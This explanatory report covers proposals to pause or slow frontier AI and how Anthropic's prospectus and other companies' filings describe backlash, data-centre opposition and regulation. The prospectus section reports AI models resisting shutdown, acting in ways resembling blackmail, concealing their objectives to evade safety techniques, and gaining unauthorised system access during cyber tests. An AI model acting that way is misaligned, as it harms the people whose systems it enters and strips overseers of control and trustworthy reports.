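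At the end of November, Anthropic first quantified how much it would pace its own development. It promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though training can continue. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and says it is so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in total.

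### The demands side by side

| Demand | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | The end of the period |
| PauseAI, from May 2023 | Frontier training worldwide | No set date | Governments, by international agreement | Proof of safety |
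| Stop AI | Development of artificial general intelligence | Permanently | Governments | Nothing |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No set date | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Anthropic's paper, June 2026 | Frontier development in several countries | Temporarily | Laboratories that verify one another's conduct | Terms agreed in advance |
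| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | Governments, once they have the tools | – |
| Amodei's plan, from September 2026 | Nothing, but self-improvement would be slower | No set date | Companies at first, then governments | Not stated |

Only Stop AI asks for a halt in the strict sense. PauseAI and the superintelligence signatories name a condition for restarting, so their demands are for pauses, though either pause could last for decades. Amodei's plan would at most delay development.

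The demands also differ in how easily an official could apply them. In 2023 an inspector could have compared the computation planned for a training run with the amount used for GPT-4. Today that threshold would cover practically every new frontier model, so a six-month pause on the 2023 terms would have a much larger effect than it would have had then. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to apply, because no such system exists and a company could keep training more capable models while insisting that none of them is superintelligent.

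The conditions for ending a pause matter just as much. Requiring "broad scientific consensus" lets any large group of sceptical researchers keep the pause in place. "Strong public buy-in" would be hard to establish, because changing a poll's wording can move the result by tens of points.

### Extinction, jobs, electricity, art and children

People who fear extinction wrote most of these texts, but many others want AI to slow down for ordinary reasons. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, describes friends who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because they expect AI to take people's jobs. Other supporters worry about electricity, inequality or cyberattacks.

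The groups can support the same statement if it is short and vague enough. In October 2025 the institute introduced its demand with a list of concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction. That range helped persuade both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, to sign. The July signatories also kept their text vague, by not naming the worst outcomes.

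Critics of AI want different remedies. A warehouse worker who fears replacement would gain little from a pause on training, because an employer could still install existing models. Neighbours of a data centre might gain nothing either, since it would keep serving customers. Parents who want chatbots kept away from children need age checks. Authors and artists mostly want consent and payment when companies train models on their work, and companies can afford that. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books, and it continued to train models.

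A company can therefore satisfy some of its opponents without satisfying the others. Someone who fears extinction, for instance, has no particular objection to a data centre that brings its own power supply and runs last year's model. Mowshowitz lists several ways that critics dismissed the July statement, including the accusation that its signatories had joined forces with the anti-data-centre movement. Some people in the extinction camp evidently regard that connection as a liability, even though anger over data centres probably helped Coxon reach his audience.

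### The case against a pause

Some opponents of a halt do not believe in the danger. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compares the intelligence of today's models to a cat's and argues that systems built on large language models will never rival human intelligence, as To Vima reports. If he is right, a pause would have drawbacks and prevent nothing. Researchers disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. Many researchers carry on with their work at that level of risk, though it can alarm people outside the field.

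Amodei (2026) accepts the danger but, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei has mainly medical benefits in mind. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Supporters of a pause can reply that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh those deaths. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year. A two-year pause would then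 mean 20 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by a quarter of one percentage point. Amodei himself believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", so his objection can hardly rest on the benefits alone.

Slowing down is worthwhile only if developers use the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense for this reason. The models of that time could not deceive anyone or act on their own to any serious degree, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so the same argument now favors slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts the premise but thinks one or two years would not be nearly enough.

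A pause would also fail to reduce the risk if rivals carried on, the objection that companies and politicians raise most often. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race unless they can make an agreement and detect cheating. The same logic applies to countries. In June, Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero and told Scientific American that even without China, Musk "would never slow down". Musk said three months later that AI should slow down, which weakens that example, although saying so commits him to little.

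Replies to this objection vary. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts more than he shows about the dangers of a Chinese lead, including which capabilities matter, how big the lead would have to be, and for how long. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with, and that other countries would follow. Lifland would reverse the usual order by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead, which a permanent ban would not allow. This plan is riskier than Anthropic's because the pause comes before any verification.

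Opponents also fear what a body strong enough to enforce a pause might do. Mowshowitz reports that some critics answered the July statement with cries of "international tyranny". An agency that could inspect every large computing centre in the world would hold a lot of power, and a pause would protect whichever companies led when it began. Supporters reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, in the company or government that wins it.

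Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes a slower pace but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing down. Jason Wolfe, one of the OpenAI employees who signed in July, likewise wants democratic processes to set the pace. Amodei's second essay partly addresses their concerns by asking for a federal law with speed limits on self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes with approval Amodei's statements that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

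## What does Anthropic's prospectus say about public backlash?

Investors were asking Anthropic about the backlash two months before they could read the prospectus. In August 2026 CNBC, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that chief financial officer Krishna Rao was taking questions from prospective investors in San Francisco. CNBC's sources expected the prospectus to cover public hostility to AI and its data centres as a "key risk factor" (CNBC's term, according to Gizmodo). Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street* describes the risk more narrowly, as opposition to data-centre construction.

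The investors repeatedly asked Rao about competition, open-source models reducing profit margins, and the effect of slower data-centre building, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*. The last question concerned sales as much as research, because an AI company can serve only as many customers as its computers can handle. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $65 billion, and the company was urging its infrastructure partners to build at full speed. In September, analyst Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook discussed data-centre opposition in the same interview as AI models going rogue (Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*).

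Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length of the risk factors as 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's IPO filing. On 2 November, Anthropic amended its filing to add third-quarter results (Tsai, 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). The warnings that reporters quoted in October come from the original version.

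Several of those warnings involve hostility to AI or to Anthropic, usually as one step in a chain of events that starts with something else. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the passages on incidents and data centres. The main sources for the political passages are *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), which reproduces the longest extracts.

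| Trigger | Who reacts | What they do | What Anthropic could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident involving any company's frontier AI | The public and regulators | Turn against the industry and impose sweeping rules | Reputation and business |
| Data-centre construction | Communities and regulators | Object, then add requirements or charges | Money, and possibly access to compute |
| Anthropic's advocacy, political contributions and executives' statements | Politicians and officials | Investigate, apply rules selectively, treat it worse in contracts and visa decisions | Government business, staff and equal treatment with rivals |
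| Anthropic's campaign for AI regulation | Policymakers | Adopt the rules it asks for | Some control over how and when it develops models, and growth |

The tenses in these passages distinguish what Anthropic admits has already happened from what it says "could" happen.

### An incident at any company

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that, even if its own models do no harm, it could suffer from "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI", which could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic does not claim in this passage that such an incident has occurred, or that the public or regulators have reacted in this way.

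Anthropic cannot remove this risk by being careful. Its safety work lowers the chance that Claude causes the incident, but does little to prevent an accident at a competitor with weaker safeguards, and legislators writing a law in a hurry may not distinguish between the two companies.

The phrase "sweeping regulatory responses" could refer to very different rules. Compulsory testing before release would add expense and delay for Anthropic, but it might hurt smaller competitors more. A moratorium on training would stop the company from improving its product at all. Shareholders would value the company very differently in those two cases, and Anthropic does not say in the passage which one it has in mind.

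Anthropic gives much more detail elsewhere about what might go wrong. It warns that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, and that highly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Claude also writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, the company warns that misbehaviour in this work could introduce flaws into the training of future models.

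Some of this has already happened, and Anthropic says so:

- Attackers have used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, to find weaknesses, write malicious software and avoid detection.
- AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.
- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.
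- Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

Mills reports that in one of those four cases, the model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

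The first steps in the chain Anthropic describes have partly happened, but sweeping regulation has not automatically followed. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is a useful comparison because it began at a competitor. Within three months, employees of several laboratories had published a statement and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with the president. Neither comes close to the regulation Anthropic describes. A larger incident, with deaths or a long power cut, might well lead to a stronger response, and the passage is presumably about such an incident.

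In an extract from the prospectus that Lansing reproduces, Anthropic warns that a safety controversy could be very damaging "whether actual or perceived, and regardless of fault or frequency". For example, if a hospital's computers failed and the press wrongly blamed Claude, Anthropic could lose customers before investigators found the real cause.

Insurance might not help much after a catastrophe. Nolan quotes a warning that the harm could exceed what any one insurer, and perhaps the entire insurance industry, could cover. That warning concerns the direct cost of an incident, but a company that didn't cause the incident would also face losses from new rules and nervous customers, and it would have no obvious insurance claim.

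### Opposition to data centres

Anthropic writes that the development of data centres has already "prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over environmental effects, the use of land and water, and who gets scarce electricity. It warns that its ability to do business could suffer if regulators respond with new requirements or charges.

The objections Anthropic names are close to the reasons people gave Gallup for opposing local data centres. A new rule on water use or a higher charge for grid connection would affect Anthropic mainly by raising its costs.

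Slower construction, which the August investors asked about, is a separate problem from higher costs. In another passage, Anthropic warns that if it cannot get enough compute, or allocates it badly, it may be "unable to train models that remain competitive" or to serve its customers adequately. Ortutay reports that warning just before the one about data centres. Together, they describe how local opposition could affect frontier development: residents block or delay data centres, the company gets less compute than it planned for, and its next model is late or less capable. But that connection is the reader's inference. Anthropic does not mention residents in the quoted warning about a shortage, and scarce chips or a rival with more money could produce the same result.

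Public opposition would often affect Anthropic indirectly, because it gets so much of its compute from other companies. The owner of a planned data centre has to win the zoning vote or pay for extra water treatment. Anthropic then receives the computers late, or pays more for them in its next contract. The Register, a technology news site that Tsai quotes, points out that much of this compute depends on companies that are both customers and competitors of Anthropic. If one of them ran short of data centres, it might prefer to keep them for its own models.

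### Backlash from politicians

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its views on regulation and safety could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". This backlash would come from politicians who dislike the company's positions, rather than from a public hostile to AI. The worried public shares many of those positions, such as support for more regulation.

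Politicians could attack Anthropic for wanting too much regulation while voters complain that the government does too little. The company could face more trouble in Washington if it moved closer to public opinion, but it could lose the public trust it has tried to earn if it stopped campaigning for regulation. Because of this conflict, a mention of "backlash" in the prospectus is not always evidence of popular anger.

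Anthropic says in its prospectus that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (quoted by Politico and reprinted by Stanciuc). The prospectus does not name President Trump. Anthropic says this criticism could lead to investigations, selective enforcement that similar rivals might not face, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for employees.

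Some of Anthropic's disputes with the government are already under way, including a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns that this dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. According to Nolan, customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or ask for extra contractual protection. A dispute that began with politicians could therefore affect private customers too. For example, a bank with no view on military AI might still hesitate to depend on a supplier that the Pentagon calls a risk.

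Being open about danger can also be a disadvantage. Anthropic writes that regulators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face, and could do so again. If Anthropic publishes a worrying test result and a competitor hides a worse one, regulators may investigate Anthropic rather than the competitor. This gives every company a reason to publish less, although securities law and new state AI safety laws limit how much it can leave out.

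Anthropic says it has taken part in politics, including through contributions and support for political organisations, and will probably continue. Shareholders who think this costs too much will have little say. The seven co-founders will keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, will appoint a majority of the board, according to The Register's account in Tsai.

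### Does Anthropic warn of a pause or a halt?

Ortutay and Lansing quote passages from the prospectus on backlash, data centres and regulation, none of which mentions a pause, a moratorium or a halt to frontier development. The quotations are only a small part of the 335-page document, so these terms could appear elsewhere in it.

The closest passage in the prospectus is about rules that Anthropic itself wants. The company has advocated oversight of frontier AI, including industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI development, so that capabilities do not advance faster than safety work. It warns that such measures would also apply to Anthropic and could raise its compliance costs, limit its products, "affect how and when we develop or release new models", or otherwise slow its growth.

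"How and when" describes a delay or a change of method. The phrase would cover three months of extra tests before a company trains its next model. It would also cover a two-year wait, but it doesn't single that case out, and it would be odd to describe a permanent ban as an effect on "when". The passage also leaves out the public. It describes Anthropic lobbying policymakers, whose decisions then affect Anthropic, and says there is no assurance that they will adopt what the company supports.

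A legal moratorium on training would also count as one of the "sweeping regulatory responses" that could follow an incident, but the phrase fits many other laws equally well, so it is not a specific warning of a moratorium.

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic published its June paper on the idea of a pause only days after filing its confidential draft. The prospectus is more cautious than the paper. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus section by section, says Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

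He also complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice. The extracts confirm his point about the passive voice. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could threaten humanity. The company reports these concerns without saying that it shares them, although its chief executive has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

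### Why a backlash could be so expensive

Any company could lose customers to bad publicity, but the danger is greater for Anthropic because it has promised to pay for enormous amounts of compute in advance and must keep improving its models to earn the money for it.

Readers of the filing give different totals for the commitments. Mills gives $750 billion, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mowshowitz both give about $800 billion, and The Register gives nearly $1 trillion. They may be counting different contracts, since the commitments include equipment leases as well as cloud services. Even the lowest total equals about 11 years of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion.

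Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. If a large bank cancelled because using Claude had become embarrassing, its payments would soon end, but Anthropic would still owe money for the computers that would have served it.

Anthropic warns that failing to meet certain obligations could put it in default on other agreements. Lenders might then demand early repayment, and the company could lose access to some of its computing infrastructure. Losing that infrastructure would leave it with less to sell when it most needed money.

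Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%, which implies costs of about $15.1 billion on revenue of $17 billion. If a boycott cut revenue by a fifth and costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $1.5 billion a quarter on this measure. It has $131 billion on hand, so it could bear that loss for many years. The adjusted figure makes the company look more profitable than the ordinary one does: in the first half of the year, it reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion but an ordinary operating loss of $693 million. Even so, a moderate fall in sales would not put Anthropic out of business at its present size.

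However, Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered. If the $750 billion in commitments fell due in equal parts over ten years, it would owe $75 billion a year, and its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is only $68 billion. The actual payments will not be equal, but the problem would be similar on most schedules. A backlash would therefore hurt Anthropic if it persuaded many companies not to sign up, even if existing customers stayed.

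Opposition to AI could therefore leave Anthropic with too little compute if data centres are blocked, or paying for idle machines if customers are reluctant to use AI. The company admits that it has underestimated its needs before, and it warns that overestimating demand would be expensive. It has to order compute years ahead, before it knows how public opposition will affect supply or demand.

Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The most ambitious part of Amodei's own proposal for pacing would limit the speed of that process.

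Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz thinks its models had compared poorly with competitors' for a while, with customers disliking several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Growth of 45% in three months is still very fast, and he mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. But if a few months of slightly weaker models can slow sales growth, a rule that held back Anthropic alone for a year would do far more damage.

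A pause that bound every developer would spare Anthropic that loss of position, which helps to explain why it wants rules to cover the whole industry. But Anthropic would still owe money for compute it had ordered partly to train new models, unless its contracts excused it when the law changed. It could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers with existing models. The warnings quoted from the prospectus include no estimate of whether those customers would pay enough to cover the commitments with no better model on the way.

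### No probabilities

The prospectus doesn't give probabilities for these warnings, and the SEC doesn't require it to. Investors can't tell from the word "could" whether the chance of sweeping regulation is one in five or one in five hundred.

In the quoted passages, Anthropic also does not estimate what new charges on data centres would cost, how much revenue it would lose after an accident at a rival, or how soon either might happen. It does not say how serious an incident must be to count as "significant". These gaps make the risks hard to compare. Higher electricity charges are probably much more likely and much less harmful than a ban on training, yet both would fit the same phrase about adversely affecting the business.

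Anthropic wrote the section for people who might buy its shares, so it treats harm to everyone else mainly as a risk to the company. Chakravorti (2026) objects to this in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* and wants AI companies to produce a second prospectus about the risks to the public.

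## How do other AI companies describe the same risk?

Microsoft warned investors about opposition to its data centres a year before Anthropic's prospectus became public, and it now describes that opposition as increasingly coordinated. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warns that AI could lead to unrest and to bans on its use. Alphabet warns that scarce power, water and land limit its expansion, but does not mention opponents in that passage.

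The table compares what the three companies write about AI and data centres in these filings: Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 (filed in February 2026), SpaceX's amended prospectus, *S-1/A* (filed on 1 June), and Microsoft's 2026 *Annual Report 10-K* (filed in July).

| | Alphabet, February 2026 | SpaceX, June 2026 | Microsoft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to AI itself | Not named, but AI may have "broad effects on society" that harm the company's reputation | Named: "societal concerns or unrest" | Partly named: incidents could "impair the acceptance of AI solutions" |
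| Opposition to data centres | Not named, only scarce power, water and land | Named: "community opposition" | Named: "community opposition, state and local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" |
| A stop to development | Not named | Not named, but governments could prohibit uses of AI | Not named, but governments could restrict the development of advanced models |
| Present or possible harm | Scarcity is present, harm to reputation possible | Possible, apart from lawsuits over gas turbines | Opposition to data centres is present, most of the rest possible |

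### Opposition to data centres

Microsoft first included the warning in a quarterly filing on 29 October 2025. "We also face community opposition, local moratoriums and hyper-local dissent," it wrote, adding that these could delay construction. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Warns Investors About Local Opposition to Data Centers* (2025) described this as a new risk. Microsoft had previously told investors that its data centres needed permitted land and predictable energy, without mentioning opposition to the permits. Delays had become expensive because the company had just spent almost $35 billion in one quarter on capital expenditure, including leases.

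Microsoft used stronger wording in its annual report nine months later. It mentioned state as well as local moratoriums on data centres and described "increasingly coordinated opposition to infrastructure development across jurisdictions", which it said involved or was influenced by elected officials, policymakers and advocacy groups. Besides delay, it now listed fewer places to build, extra compliance obligations and higher costs as possible consequences.

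These changes matter because a company can often avoid a local moratorium by building in the next town, but a state moratorium covers every town in the state. Coordination also makes moving less useful, since the company may face the same objections, and perhaps the same lawyers, at its second site. Microsoft does not say in this passage how many projects it has lost or how much computing capacity they would have provided, so investors cannot tell whether the problem is minor or a serious constraint.

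In January 2026, between the two filings, Microsoft tried to win communities over with a five-point plan. *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) promised that the company would be "a good neighbor" wherever it builds, owns or operates data centres. According to Axios' *Microsoft says its data centers won't burden the locals* (2026), residents of Caledonia, Wisconsin, had rejected its plans to build there. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that a site could employ a few thousand construction workers for 10 or 15 years as it expanded, though fewer people would work there afterwards.

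Microsoft had already been defeated in Caledonia, which helps explain why it writes "we face" rather than "we could face". The stronger wording in July also suggests that the community plan had not solved the problem by then, although six months is a short time to change local opinion.

Microsoft's difficulties could also affect other AI developers. Microsoft is rapidly expanding its hosting of other companies' services, and some of its strategic partners are also major customers of its cloud.

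SpaceX is more tentative, warning that growing scrutiny of data centres' environmental impact "could lead to community opposition", fines or orders to change how it operates. But in the next sentence it says that several parties have already threatened or brought lawsuits alleging that it ran gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. SpaceX says it has since obtained permits. If a court cancelled them or ordered the turbines to stop, the company would lose power that its data centres there need.

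The Southaven dispute threatens computers that SpaceX already uses, whereas a moratorium on new data centres usually does not affect existing ones. SpaceX is especially exposed to such disputes because it relies heavily on natural gas to power its data centres.

The word "could" is also less informative in SpaceX's prospectus than in most filings. At the start of its risk factors, the company states that its references to past events are only examples and do not indicate whether a given risk has already occurred. The phrase "could lead to community opposition" therefore does not imply that SpaceX had faced no opposition.

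SpaceX also hopes to put AI computers in orbit, where there would be no local residents to object. Its main reasons are the cost and availability of energy, and it acknowledges that nobody has operated such a system before. SpaceX might need up to a million satellites, which would require a different set of approvals, including for radio spectrum and orbital debris.

In its annual report, Alphabet writes that its ability to expand is "increasingly constrained by the availability of power, water, and land". It doesn't mention residents there, but their opposition can be one cause of the shortage. For example, Alphabet cannot build on a farm if the county refuses to rezone it. An investor who reads only about scarce land might assume that Alphabet could solve the problem by bidding more.

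Alphabet is more direct about the consequences, warning that failing to secure enough capacity in time "would limit our ability to train models and serve Cloud customers". This warning covers shortages of chips as well as land, so it is not a prediction about local protests. But Alphabet does confirm that a shortage of data centres, whatever the cause, would affect the training of new models as well as sales. Alphabet reports in its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) that it has updated its risk factors since February, so this wording may have changed.

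### Hostility to AI itself

Press coverage made SpaceX's warnings look narrower than they are. In August, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported that the SpaceX prospectus mentioned backlash in connection with Grok, xAI's chatbot, but did not appear to mention philosophical opposition to AI.

SpaceX warns that Grok features such as a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode could provoke "user or advertiser backlash". Regulators and law enforcement authorities in several countries are investigating allegations that people used its AI products to make explicit images of others without their consent, or sexualised images of children. The company also faces lawsuits over this. Advertisers on X, its social network, generally have no long-term commitments and can leave quickly. SpaceX could respond to this kind of backlash by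 removing a feature, but that would not satisfy people who object to AI itself.

SpaceX also gives a much broader warning in the prospectus. If people come to see AI as "significantly disruptive to society", the result could be government restrictions or prohibitions on its use, "societal concerns or unrest", or both. Any of these could harm the company's ability to develop, deploy or sell AI. The warning is easy to miss because it comes late in a long passage about faulty and harmful output.

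SpaceX's warning could apply even without an accident, because AI that worked perfectly could still seem disruptive if employers used it to replace a large share of their staff. Anthropic's warning of "public backlash", by contrast, begins with a safety incident. SpaceX's warning is closer to public opinion on this point, since polls find that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

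SpaceX mentions another possible source of hostility, its work for the US government, which provided about a fifth of its revenue in 2025. It warns that consumers, businesses and foreign governments might avoid its products because they see the company as closely aligned with the US military. Anthropic fears losing customers for the opposite reason, its dispute with the Pentagon.

Microsoft emphasizes mistakes more. It warns that poor practices "by Microsoft or others" could lead to incidents that make people less willing to accept AI, so, like Anthropic, it could suffer for a competitor's failure. It also admits that AI products it offers or supports have already had unintended consequences, and says these may cause public controversy over privacy, employment and other issues.

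The word "backlash" appears near the end of Microsoft's risk factors, among the "General Risks" that could apply to any company. Microsoft says that customers, governments, advocacy groups and employees might object to its products, political positions or charitable work. It lists opposition to its data centres separately, among the specific risks to its operations.

In its main warning about AI, Alphabet writes that unintended consequences of its AI tools may harm human rights, privacy, employment or "other social concerns", and that lawsuits, damage to its reputation and closer regulatory scrutiny may follow. These risks all begin with harm that Alphabet's own products cause. The warning does not cover a campaign by a hostile public against the whole industry, even if Alphabet lost customers as a result.

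### Limits on building more capable models

Microsoft comes closest to warning about an interruption to frontier development. It writes that governments may impose "restrictions on the development, deployment, availability, or cross-border access to advanced AI models" for reasons of safety, cybersecurity and national security. Restrictions on development could include a moratorium on training, but also a rule requiring guards and background checks at laboratories. Microsoft does not mention public pressure as a reason, although a legislature responding to frightened voters would probably cite safety.

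The prohibitions SpaceX mentions concern the use of AI. If a government banned chatbots in schools, for example, xAI could still train a more capable model, but it would have fewer places to sell it. A wide enough ban on use could eventually make training unprofitable. SpaceX also writes that new laws could "delay or halt" the deployment of systems that use its AI products, which refers to putting products into service rather than to training.

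Alphabet reports that US state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, including some on "fundamental model research and development". A bill about research need not restrict it, however, and many bills never become law. The two state laws that Alphabet describes, in California and New York, impose safety and reporting obligations on frontier developers. Alphabet also notes that the White House was moving towards deregulation. An investor reading this account would expect more paperwork and conflicting rules rather than an order to stop development.

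All three companies therefore warn that governments could make AI more expensive to build or harder to sell. Anthropic goes slightly further, warning that rules it supports could affect "how and when" it develops models, but it doesn't warn of a halt either.

### Why the warnings differ

Timing explains part of the difference. Alphabet filed its annual report in February 2026, before the sharp rise in opposition to local data centres that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that summer. Microsoft filed its latest report after that rise. But Microsoft had published its first warning in October 2025, so Alphabet's lawyers could have used it as a model in February if they thought the risk was material.

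They may have thought it was not. Alphabet earned more than 70% of its revenue from online advertising in 2025, and losing a few sites would not endanger that business in the short term. SpaceX has much more at stake relative to its size. In the first quarter of 2026, AI accounted for $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital expenditure, or 76%, and its AI division made an operating loss of $2.5 billion. Delays in getting its AI computers into service would postpone the revenue that is supposed to justify the spending.

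This explanation does not fit Microsoft, which gives the most detailed warning about local opposition despite having other large businesses. Its wording more likely reflects its experience in Caledonia. Lawyers at similar companies can also disagree about what is material.

How much a company says about a risk also depends on the type of document. SpaceX and Anthropic were selling shares to the public for the first time, when the penalties for leaving something out are harsh, and both wrote very long risk sections. Risk sections in annual reports are usually shorter. The one in Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026) takes up about 11 pages, compared with Anthropic's 93. A topic that gets a paragraph in a prospectus may get only a clause in an annual report, or be left out.

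Companies also appear to borrow wording from one another. Alphabet wrote in February that energy supply "is constrained globally due to the significant increase in demand" from AI, and SpaceX used the same words four months later. Both also warn of "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". If another company copies Microsoft's sentence about moratoriums on data centres, it may not have faced a moratorium itself.

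### OpenAI and other large companies

OpenAI would be the most useful comparison with Anthropic, since it also depends on selling frontier models and has been the target of protests. But OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, so its risk factors are unknown. When it announced the filing in June, it said it had not decided when to go public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It has since postponed the offering, and it does not have to publish the prospectus unless it resumes its plans.

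Most large listed companies use AI rather than build it, and they now warn about it too. In October 2025 the Conference Board, a business research group, reported that 72% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed at least one material AI risk in their annual reports in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38%, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%.

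The reputational risks in that count are mostly about a company's own use of AI going wrong, such as a bank's chatbot giving customers bad advice, rather than customers objecting to chatbots on principle. The share of companies reporting an AI risk rose sixfold between 2023 and 2025, while public concern about AI hardly changed in Pew's surveys. The increase is therefore more likely due to ordinary businesses adopting AI, and lawyers mentioning it more often, than to public hostility.

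## How much can be inferred from a risk factor?

A risk factor is fairly reliable evidence of problems a company already has, because shareholders can sue a company that presents past events as mere possibilities. It reveals little about how likely managers think a future event is. Anthropic's warnings confirm that politicians have criticised it and that data centres have caused controversy, but they don't show that its managers expect a halt.

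Some people dismiss a risk section as boilerplate in which lawyers list every conceivable risk. Others reason that managers must believe what they sign, since investors can sue them over it.

### Do companies list everything?

Many filings look like boilerplate. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) quote one from the gun maker Remington Arms that warns of "weather and other Acts of God". They also quote a securities lawyer who summarizes risk factor sections as "Seriously–anything can happen."

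But companies leave out many risks. A pandemic was an obvious danger before COVID-19, yet fewer than 21% of American annual reports from 2018 mentioned one, according to research by Timothy Loughran and Bill McDonald that Roddel describes in *Most firms neglected to include pandemic in annual risk assessments*. *COVID-19 Paper*, from the German business university KLU, gives 19% for a set of American companies that reported a year later. A missing warning is therefore poor evidence that a risk is small, and this applies to Alphabet's silence about local opposition to data centres.

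The companies that warned of a pandemic had more volatile shares when one arrived. The KLU researchers concluded that investors saw these companies as riskier. Many of them may have been more exposed, since an airline has more reason to mention a pandemic than a software company does, but the warning was informative in either case.

### What the finance research found

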